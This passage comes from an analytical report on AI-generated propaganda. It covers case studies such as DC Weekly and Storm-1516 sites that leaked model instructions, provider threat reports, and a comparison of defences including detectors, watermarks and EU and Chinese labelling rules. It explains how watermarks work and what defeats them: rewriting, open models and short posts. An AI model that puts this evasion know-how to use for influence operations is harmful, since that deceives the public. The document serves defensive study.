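The experiment also gives a realistic measure of how much of GPT-2's output was usable. Weiss kept 48 percent of the drafts, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the Cornell team's news stories. At the pay and working speeds assumed earlier, a propagandist with Weiss's success rate would have cut labour costs by about two-thirds. But Weiss kept comments both for and against the plan, so a campaign for one side would have had to discard more.

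Weiss tested only human readers, so the result doesn't show that a detection program would have missed the comments. The setting also suited the attacker because the website required no account and officials had to consider whatever arrived, so Weiss didn't have to build accounts or find an audience. GPT-2 was good enough to produce large numbers of fake comments where little besides the text could reveal that they were fake.

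### A propaganda site before and after AI

A Russian-linked website began using AI partway through its operation, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure the effect of AI on a real influence campaign. The site, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Most of its articles were filler that made it look genuine. Among them, the operators planted more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

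Before 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and changed little except the name of the source. After that date, it used a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One rewritten article from the first day carried a note naming GPT-3 as the model.

For *Generative propaganda*, Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers left out two slow months just before the switch because including them would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else had changed at the same time.

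The effort saved on writing probably doesn't explain the increase, because copying an article takes even less work than having a model rewrite it. The model probably widened the choice of sources instead. The old method depended on a few sources that already had the right slant, whereas a model could add the slant to an ordinary news report or translate a Russian one. Leaked notes show a model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to publish.

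The range of subjects also seems to have widened. A measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it averages how many topics each article combines, so it is only indirect evidence of the range across the whole site. Articles also mentioned guns and crime more often, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

Rewriting made the site's articles harder to trace by their wording. Researchers could match every earlier article to its source word for word, but searches for phrases from the rewritten articles found nothing. They could still match many rewritten articles to their sources by their shared facts, quotations, pictures and publication dates.

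The use of AI came to light because the operators carelessly left the model's remarks about its instructions in a few articles, where people could recognise them without a detector. One remark described the article's tone as critical of US support for Ukraine.

The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023. Within months, several sites that worked the same way had appeared under the names of other American cities. The operators had lost a website, but they could fill a new one quickly.

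### The instructions behind 84 fake news sites

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026), a later study, revealed much more about how the operators of such sites produced their text. It examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The websites belonged to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a research team at the security company Recorded Future, had already exposed the campaign in 2025.

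For comparison, the researchers first collected 2,385 human-written press articles on similar subjects from the same year. They then measured how the two collections differed.

| Measure | Press articles | Propaganda articles |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences containing a quotation | 32% | 11% |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | nearly 10% |

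The objectivity score compares names and other factual details with words that express opinion. The propaganda was also more negative, and by one measure it became more negative towards the end of each article. These differences alone don't show that a machine wrote an article, because human propagandists also write vague and negative ones.

Next, the researchers had a language model search every article for traces of its instructions. It found them on 50 of the 84 websites and sorted them into three types:

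| Type of leak | Articles |
|---|---|
| Comments by the model on its task or the source article | 115 |
| Claims to be an expert, as the instructions had apparently asked | 81 |
| Stray English in a French article | 42 |

One article ended with the model's ten-point checklist of the instructions it had followed. These included rewriting the source in French, leaving out any mention of other media, condemning Presidents Macron and Zelensky, and writing positively about President Putin.

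The researchers then compared these orders with their measurements. For example, an order to leave out other media should reduce quotations, and the propaganda contained about a third as many as the press articles. The full checklist appears in only one article, so it can't prove that every article followed the same ten points. But the checklist matches patterns across the whole collection, which makes a common set of instructions more likely.

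The three types of leak add up to 238 articles, or 9 percent of the collection. An article picked at random would probably have shown nothing suspicious, but most of the websites contained at least one leak. The count is approximate because a model did the searching and the researchers didn't check its accuracy against human judgments.

Finally, Icard and colleagues tried to identify the language model. Their method relies on the tendency of language models to change machine-written text less than human text when asked to rewrite it. They measured the similarity of each article to its rewritten version as

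similarity = 1 − (number of character edits) / (length of the longer text)

If turning an article into its rewrite takes 600 edits and the longer of the two has 2,000 characters, the similarity is 0.7. Insikt Group had named three versions of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, as the likely sources. The researchers ran the test with those three and with four other models for comparison.

All three Llama models changed the propaganda less than the press articles, as expected if Llama had written it. But two comparison models, Mistral and one based on it, did the same, and Mistral showed the largest difference of all. The propaganda also differed from the press articles in style and subject, which could affect how much a model rewrites. The results are compatible with Insikt Group's conclusion but don't single out Llama. The test also takes about 95 hours of graphics-processor time for each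 model.

Insikt Group believed that the operators ran their models on their own machines and used versions without the usual refusals. If so, no company could have seen their requests or closed their accounts. But anyone could still read the leaked instructions on the public websites.

### Finding campaigns by grouping posts

Icard and colleagues already knew which websites to examine, but on a social network, an investigator must first find the suspicious posts among millions of ordinary ones. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) looks for "micro-campaigns", small groups of coordinated machine-written messages. The method runs a detector on each message, then combines the results by user, time and topic, because many texts together provide more evidence than one.

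An invented example shows how the grouping helps. Suppose people write 1,000 posts an hour about an election debate, and the detector wrongly flags 2 percent of them, or about 20. If a propagandist adds 50 machine-written posts in one hour and the detector catches 40, that hour has about 60 flags instead of 20, far more than chance would produce if the detector's errors were independent.

A third of those flags are still wrong, so the next step is to group them by user. If the 50 machine-written posts came from five accounts, each account has about eight flags in ten posts, while an ordinary user with ten posts usually has none.

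Grimme tested the detection method by mixing GPT-generated messages into real streams of posts. A RoBERTa detector performed best of those compared, and grouping its results revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns. The method then found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity in real posts about the 2024 US presidential election.

The artificial campaigns are the stronger evidence, because Grimme knew which messages a machine had written. Nobody knows that for the election posts, so a rise in flagged posts could mean more propaganda, more ordinary users writing with ChatGPT, or a new topic on which the detector misclassifies human writing. Someone would have to examine the accounts to tell these apart, so the method is most useful for choosing which accounts to investigate.

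### What a model provider can see

A model provider's records also cover requests that never lead to a public post. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that made up personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks, and used it to polish work reports that revealed their security precautions.

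A detector that scans public posts would miss those reports. The requests for code also complicate the earlier conclusion that machine writing doesn't make accounts cheaper. The operator still has to buy phone confirmations, but a language model can reduce the work of running the accounts afterwards.

Connecting one operation to another is harder. OpenAI examined a group of accounts it called "Tech and Tariffs" and found overlaps with earlier operations from China. One account on X had posted images of the Philippine president that fake accounts from an earlier operation had also shared. OpenAI considered this suggestive but not conclusive. Unrelated accounts can easily end up sharing the same image.

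Many requests also look innocent on their own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share of the activity the company investigates in a "gray zone", such as translating a text or building a website. A provider needs other evidence to know that the user is a propagandist.

Operators can also return after being exposed, or divide their work among several AI companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2024. A year later the operation was using OpenAI's models again, this time for content aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. It made videos with other companies' tools, so each company would have seen only part of the campaign.

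### More output, uncertain influence

Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it remains uncertain whether the campaigns change public opinion, according to *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026). The fears of 2019 often combined these two questions. Propagandists also use AI for work that the public never sees. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral.

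On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* exposed two influence operations that reached further than most. OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that a Russian operation scored 5 and an Iranian one 4.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. It worked through the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank led by an invented woman called Mia Clark. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

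ChatGPT wrote little of what the public read. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used it mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the center's published material seemed to be original research by the local employees. However, the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents.

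Those internal reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russian group probably controlled the center and wasn't just observing it. OpenAI could not have learned this from the wording of the center's articles, since people had written most of them.

OpenAI based the high rating partly on reactions from journalists and governments. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply. The Bolivian government issued a denial, which shows that the claim had spread far enough to worry officials, but not how many people believed it. Because the claim was released as a recording, a detector of machine-written text would not have examined it.

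The Iranian operation depended more on written articles. Johnson reports that its operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched stories to real news outlets. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published almost 100 articles under the false names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) adds that the journalists posed as Westerners and that the network posted more after the United States and Iran went to war in 2026. Many of the articles drew few comments or reactions.

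A propagandist can also pay for such placements. Forbidden Stories and its partners analysed leaked financial tables from "the Company", a Russian influence organisation that paid journalists and outlets up to $600 for an article in Benin, up to $2,500 in Argentina and up to $10,000 for one about Libya. Generating a 1,000-word article with GPT-5.6 Luna costs less than a fifth of a cent, so getting the text for free would have saved the Company almost nothing on these placements.

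The invented journalists, by contrast, may have saved the Iranian operation a lot of money, since 100 paid articles at $600 each would have cost $60,000. An editor who accepts a convincing article from a stranger gives the operation an audience for free, so in that case better text does make distribution cheaper. The weak response from readers suggests that the audience was small or uninterested, but the method doesn't require thousands of fake accounts.

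OpenAI thought the Iranian activity resembled the work of a company running campaigns for hire, and "Stop News" also appeared consistent with a marketing company's work. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. This supports the prediction that cheaper text would attract new propagandists, although a few known cases can't show how much the market has grown.

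### Operations that nobody has found

The operations described here were all discovered, and discovered operations are probably more careless than the rest. DC Weekly and the French websites published articles that still contained their instructions to the language model. An operator who read each article before publishing it would have removed most of that evidence. As Icard and colleagues point out, the absence of leaked instructions doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

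A model provider's records cover only its own customers, so someone who runs Llama privately won't appear in an OpenAI report. OpenAI's cases may therefore overstate the share of propagandists who use commercial models, and they can't show how many have switched to open ones.

The effect on estimates of influence is less clear. A campaign that reaches millions attracts journalists and fact-checkers, so investigators are more likely to find it than one that nobody reads. Few enormous campaigns, then, probably remain hidden. But a campaign can also succeed without attracting attention, for example by placing articles that editors and readers never question. If investigators miss such campaigns, the known cases would make operations look less effective than they are.

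OpenAI also benefits from showing that it catches propagandists and that they achieve little with its products. The ratings of 4 and 5 don't help it show the latter, which makes them more believable. Outsiders can check the published articles, fact-checks and official denials, but they have to trust OpenAI's account of the private requests and internal reports. Wack and colleagues published their data, so other researchers can repeat their analysis. Icard and colleagues published the propaganda articles but not the press articles, which are under copyright restrictions. Others can therefore check the leaked instructions, but they can't simply repeat the comparisons between the two collections.

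The number of reported operations also depends on how many people are looking for them. Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations. After such cuts, reported cases could fall even if the number of operations did not.

The clearest evidence in these investigations came from leaked instructions, repeated text and the provider's records, and detector scores rarely mattered. This supports OpenAI's 2019 view that defence need not depend on recognising machine writing. But the evidence is biased in favour of that view, because investigators are least likely to have found an operator with a private model, careful editors and convincing accounts, who would leave them little except the text.

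## What each defence does to a propagandist's costs

Detector scores have rarely exposed a real influence operation, so text detection is only one defence among several. A fair way to compare them is to ask how much each one raises the cost of reaching a reader, and what it costs everyone else. A propagandist's cost per reader is

(t + r + a/k) / v

Here t is the price of generating a post, r is the pay for reviewing it, a is the cost of an account, k is the number of posts the account publishes before the platform closes it, and v is the number of people who read each post.

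Suppose GPT-5.6 Luna writes 40-token posts for about 0.005 cents each and nobody reviews them. An account costs 60 cents, with 10 cents for phone confirmation and 50 cents for six minutes of work at $5 an hour. Each account lasts for 100 posts, and 20 people read each post. The table changes one of these values at a time.

| Change | Cost of reaching 1,000 readers |
|---|---|
| None | $0.30 |
| Text costs ten times as much | $0.32 |
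| Accounts cost twice as much | $0.60 |
| Half as many people read each post | $0.60 |
| Accounts close after 10 posts instead of 100 | $3.00 |
| A person has to review every post | $4.47 |

The figures for setup time, account life and readers are invented, but text makes up less than 1 percent of the total cost, so the pattern would hold even if those figures changed a lot. Making text more expensive barely affects the propagandist's total cost, while closing accounts sooner multiplies it. Having people review each draft raises it even more. Investigators push careful operators to do this when they publish the stray instructions they find in fake articles, though a second language model could do part of the reading for almost nothing.

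*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* groups defences by the stage they interrupt: building a model, getting access to it, distributing the text, or changing readers' beliefs. It finds "no silver bullet" and warns some proposals are probably socially infeasible. In the example above, distribution accounts for nearly all the cost.

### Detectors as a filter for investigators

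A platform can set the detector's threshold strict enough that it seldom flags human posts, and use the flags to choose which accounts a person should investigate rather than to delete posts automatically.

Suppose 1,000 machine-run accounts and 99,000 ordinary ones each publish 100 posts. The detector flags 5 percent of machine-written posts and 0.1 percent of human ones, and an account goes to an investigator after three flags. If the detector's errors are independent, the investigator receives about 880 of the machine-run accounts and 15 of the ordinary ones. At ten minutes per account and $15 an hour, checking them costs about $2,200. In the earlier example, with the same number of posts, it cost about $147,000 to review individual posts flagged at a looser threshold.

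Replacing the 880 accounts would cost the propagandist only about $530, so the platform still spends more than its opponent loses. The propagandist also loses the followers and posting history those accounts had built up, which take longer to replace.

The investigator can't rely on the flags alone, because some honest users trigger them repeatedly and an account without flags isn't necessarily human. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it is much easier to identify text as very likely synthetic than to be confident that it isn't.

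### Metadata and account enforcement

Investigators can confirm their suspicions with metadata, such as the accounts' network addresses, timing and social links. Solaiman and colleagues found that Twitter, Facebook, Google and Microsoft all emphasised such signals in their public statements on malicious activity. Their paper also cites academic work that identified bots from time zones, device information and patterns of deleting posts.

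OpenAI's 2019 report predicted that metadata would stay central however well detectors performed, because better text generators would not make it obsolete. Metadata also helps a platform justify removing an account, since 50 supposedly unrelated users posting from one device is stronger evidence than a writing style. The report added that metadata was not a complete solution and that online abuse might never be fully solvable.

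Account enforcement works mainly by lowering k, the number of posts an account publishes before the platform closes it. It is more powerful when accounts share addresses, devices or schedules, because one investigation can then link them. If it links 50 accounts, the operator loses $30 at the prices assumed above, instead of 60 cents for a single account. Keeping the accounts separate prevents this but takes more work per account, which also raises a.

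This defence is weak where a site collects little metadata, as in the Medicaid consultation. It also works poorly when a propagandist employs real people or places articles with genuine news outlets, because the accounts involved behave normally. Honest users lose some privacy, since a platform has to collect the same data about everyone. Students in one residence or workers in one office may also look coordinated because they share a network address.

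### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Proof of personhood is evidence that a distinct living person controls an account. The evidence could be a government document, a scan of the person's face or iris, or a statement from people who already have accounts. It doesn't have to reveal the person's name to the platform. With suitable cryptography, someone can show that they hold a valid credential without showing which one.

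With this method, an operator would pay to borrow a real person's identity instead of paying 10 cents for a phone confirmation. If borrowing an identity cost $5 and setting up the account still took six minutes, reaching 1,000 readers would cost $2.75 instead of $0.30. A platform that allows one account per person could also stop a banned user from buying another account, so the operator would have to keep finding new people willing to lend their identities.

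Some people would still rent out their credentials, and a state agency can use its own staff. The proof also doesn't show who wrote a post, so a verified person can publish machine-written propaganda in large volumes. The method therefore limits the number of false supporters more than the amount of text.

These checks place a heavy burden on honest users. Dissidents, whistle-blowers and victims of abuse may depend on anonymity, and if the system stores identities, a leak or a government order could expose them. People without documents or a suitable phone might lose access. The checks seem easier to justify for a public consultation, where officials must consider every comment, than for all social media. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* separately suggests that bodies relying on public input should reduce their exposure to misleading AI content.

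### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical signal that a model's operator builds into its text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method changes only the source of the randomness that chooses among suitable words. A simplified version has five steps:

1. The model calculates the probabilities of the next word as usual.
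2. The program draws two candidates from those probabilities. After "The mayor opened the new", it might draw "bridge" and "library".
3. The program combines a secret key with the preceding few words and each candidate. The calculation gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
4. The program writes the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. If "bridge" scores 0 and "library" scores 1, it writes "library".
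5. To check a text later, someone with the key recalculates the score of every word and takes the average.

Human writing is unrelated to the key, so its average score is about 0.5. In watermarked text, whenever the two candidates differ, the chosen word scores 1 three times out of four. A word's score depends on the words before it, so "library" can score 1 in one sentence and 0 in another, and no word becomes more common overall. When only one continuation fits, such as "4" after "2 + 2 =", both candidates are the same and the word carries no signal.

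The table shows how much watermarked text a checker would catch if that text averaged 0.6 and the checker wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of human texts.

| Length in tokens | Watermarked texts caught |
|---|---|
| 40 | 13% |
| 200 | 69% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% |

SynthID-Text runs several rounds of this contest for each word, which should give better results than the table shows. A platform can also pool the posts from one account, since 25 posts of 40 tokens contain as much text as one 1,000-token post. Pooling suits the watermark better than ordinary detectors, because a person's natural style is unrelated to the secret key and so shouldn't cause repeated false flags.

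The best evidence on watermarking from real use concerns the quality of the text. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind used a watermarked model for part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference either. These tests show that a company can watermark text without making it noticeably worse for customers, but they didn't measure how well the watermark survives a propagandist's edits.

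Anthropic acknowledges that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but that replacing every word will. InfoQ (2026) reports that open-source developers began producing tools to counter the watermarks within hours of their introduction.

A more basic limit on watermarking is that propagandists can run freely downloadable models on their own computers. The watermark is added as a program picks each word, and whoever runs the model controls that program. Google has released its text watermarking code for open models, but a propagandist has no reason to switch it on. Developers could publish "radioactive data", marked text that leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it, but this would do nothing about models that already exist.

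Like monitoring by a provider, a watermark can raise a propagandist's costs only slightly, because the propagandist can switch to an unmarked open model for little extra money.

For honest users, the main problem with a watermark is that people may misinterpret it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark may appear on human writing that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. Anthropic says light proofreading usually leaves too few of the model's words for the mark to be detected, but translations do carry it. A teacher or editor who treats the mark as proof of machine authorship could wrongly accuse someone who wrote the original in another language.

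### Marking duties in the European Union

Watermarks spread in 2026 largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain two duties that apply to text. Providers, the companies that offer an AI system, must mark its output in a form that software can read and provide a way to detect it. Deployers, the organisations and professionals who use the system, must visibly disclose that text is machine-written when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

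Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). It gave extra time to providers whose generative systems were already on the market before 2 August. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this grace period ended on 2 December. A Commission web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), still gave 2 August as the starting date after a November update.

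Many providers follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which is a recognised way to show compliance. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the Code requires a watermark only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, estimates this limit at about 150 words and cites Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, as saying that watermarks harm quality only in very short texts.

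The threshold leaves out most social media posts. A propagandist's 40-token post is a fifth of that length, so the Code doesn't require the provider to mark it. Fake news articles are usually long enough to require a mark. A provider may choose to mark shorter texts too, but platforms can't rely on that.

The law also exempts spell-checking, translation and minor changes of style, but it requires a mark on summaries and substantial rewrites. Anthropic marks translations anyway, because its model generates every word of them.

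The visible disclosure requirement has two large exemptions. It doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It also doesn't apply if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking, not just a quick grammar check, and the public must be able to find contact details for the responsible person or organisation.

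A paid influence operation would not qualify as personal use, and the labelling duty covers operators outside the EU who direct their text at EU readers. If these rules had applied to a site like DC Weekly and it had targeted Europeans, it would have needed to label its machine-written articles. A front organisation might name an editor and claim to have reviewed its articles, so an authority would have to investigate whether anyone had checked the facts.

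National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These fines are a serious threat to OpenAI or Google, but a hidden foreign agency can ignore them. The deployer's duty will therefore mostly bind honest publishers and identifiable marketing companies. Including marketing companies matters because some companies sell influence campaigns.

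Another gap is that the rules cover complete AI systems, even open-source ones, but a bare downloadable model is only a component, and the European Commission merely encourages its developer to build in marking. The European Commission's (2026) list of companies that signed the part of the Code for providers includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or xAI. Companies that haven't signed must still obey the law and show by other means that they do.

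Checking a post currently means running each provider's detector separately, because each provider holds its own key. The Code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. It also makes detection free in principle, and guarantees fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and authorities unlimited free access. Social networks that only host posts have no duty to mark them under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve existing marks. The Digital Services Act separately requires the largest networks to reduce the risk of disinformation, and the marks could help them do so.

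### China's labelling rules

China gives platforms a more direct role. Under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025, AI services must generally show readers a notice in or around generated text and add a label to the metadata of generated files. Social platforms must check files for that label and tell readers when content is, or may be, machine-generated. Users must declare any generated content they publish, and no one may remove or forge the labels.

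A user can ask for text without the visible notice. The service must then tell the user that they are responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months. These records make covert use riskier, but they reduce the anonymity of people with legitimate reasons to want unlabelled text.

Several government agencies enforce the duties with penalties from existing laws. The duties extend to platforms, so they interfere with distribution, the most expensive part of propaganda. But copied text loses the metadata of its original file, and the checks do not cover foreign networks. The duties would therefore do little to stop an operation in China from posting to American or European readers.

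### Controlling models at the source

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was an early attempt to limit misuse by controlling access. Solaiman and colleagues argued that the nine-month delay gave researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical. They expected the delay to affect mainly users with low or moderate skills, because a determined group could build its own copy.

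Delaying GPT-2's release could add no more to a capable propagandist's costs than the price of training a copy, which was about $43,000 in 2019 if Karpathy's later estimate is right. Over ten million posts, that is less than half a cent each. The delay may also have been shorter in practice, since a Brown University team published a similar model in August 2019, partly to show that it could be done.

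The delay also burdened other people. OpenAI gave four research organisations early access and had to negotiate terms with each. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard agreement would suit every case, and that each additional partner increased the risk of a leak. They also worried about researchers who couldn't afford to train such models themselves.

In 2019 Grover's developers argued for publishing strong generators to help defenders, while OpenAI's researchers stressed that publishing them added to the risk of misuse. Later tests support part of each argument.

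The release of open models has since settled much of the dispute in practice, because attackers and defenders can both download capable generators. Withholding one more model of similar quality would protect very little, though withholding one much more persuasive than anything available might still matter. Controls on the sale of AI chips, another proposal in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, would also offer little protection, because a model good enough for short posts runs on ordinary hardware.

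Whether to publish detectors is a harder choice. OpenAI released the code for its GPT-2 detector to help researchers, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could also use it to avoid detection. The free watermark checkers in the EU Code create a similar risk, since a propagandist can use them to learn whether a watermark has survived. Keeping such tools private would prevent this, but it would make it harder for a wrongly accused person to challenge the result and for outsiders to measure the error rate.

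Musser calculates that monitoring by providers has little effect on a propagandist's costs, but the calculation leaves out a provider's ability to expose a whole campaign as well as close an account. An exposed operator can lose a website, a false identity and the trust of editors. To find these campaigns, however, providers have to examine their customers' private requests. They also have to share what they learn, because a social network usually can't tell which model wrote a post.

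### Helping readers identify trustworthy sources

Genuine publishers can mark their own work instead of waiting for others to identify fakes. C2PA is an open standard for attaching cryptographically signed information to a file. If a newspaper signs a photograph or document, a reader's software can confirm who signed it and whether it has changed since.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that such metadata can disappear when someone uploads a file, changes its format or takes a screenshot. Ordinary text loses it when a reader copies the words. If OpenAI's tool finds no metadata or watermark in an image, the result is inconclusive about where the image came from.

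Signatures make it harder to impersonate a known newspaper, but they don't stop someone from inventing a news site and signing everything it publishes. They also wouldn't have stopped the Iranian operation that placed articles in real outlets, because those outlets would have signed the articles. Small publishers could suffer if readers came to distrust unsigned work.

Fact-checking checks the claim itself, so it works whether a person or a machine wrote the text. It can make a false story less useful to the propagandist and force them to invent another, but inventing a story still takes far less work than checking one.

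Public education is meant to reduce the effect of each post. OpenAI hoped in 2019 that people would learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more". But general mistrust also harms genuine writers. In the Medicaid experiment, people attributed about a third of the human comments to a bot, and an official who did the same would have ignored real citizens.

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) measured this side effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false information but also made true information seem less credible.

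When most news is true, a lesson in spotting false news can do more harm than good if it makes readers even slightly less trusting of true news. Suppose one article in 100 is false, and the lesson persuades readers to reject an extra 20 percent of false articles and an extra 5 percent of true ones. For every false article they newly reject, they newly reject about 25 true ones. The lesson could still be worthwhile, because a false article may do more harm than a true one does good. But teaching people to check particular sources and claims seems safer than teaching them to doubt everything.

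Visible AI labels have a similar drawback. Uuk cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. Labels could therefore shrink the audience of publishers who disclose their use of AI, while propagandists who leave the labels off keep theirs.

| Defence | Cost it raises | How it fails | Burden on honest users |
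|---|---|---|---|
| Detector as a filter | Replacing closed accounts | Short, disguised or privately fine-tuned text | Some mistaken investigations |
| Account enforcement | Building accounts and keeping them apart | Real employees, genuine outlets, sites with little metadata | Loss of privacy; shared addresses look suspicious |
| Proof of personhood | Finding a willing person for each account | People rent out their credentials | Less anonymity; some people lose access |
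| Text watermark | Rewriting text or switching models | Open models, short posts, heavy rewriting | Marks on edited or translated work |
| Legal marking duties | Legal risk for identifiable companies | Hidden and foreign operators ignore them | Compliance work; smaller audiences for labelled text |
| Provider monitoring | Replacing accounts and exposed identities | Privately run open models | Companies examine private requests |
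| Staged release | Training a copy of the model | Other groups publish similar models | Slower research and fewer useful products |
| Publishing generators and detectors | Evading better detectors | Attackers use the same tools | Some additional misuse |
| Publisher signatures | Impersonating a known outlet | Invented outlets; planted articles | Unsigned work may look suspicious |
| Fact-checking | Replacing discredited stories | New claims are cheaper than checks | Some loss of trust in true news |
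| Public education | Making posts more convincing | Readers misjudge what is genuine | General distrust |
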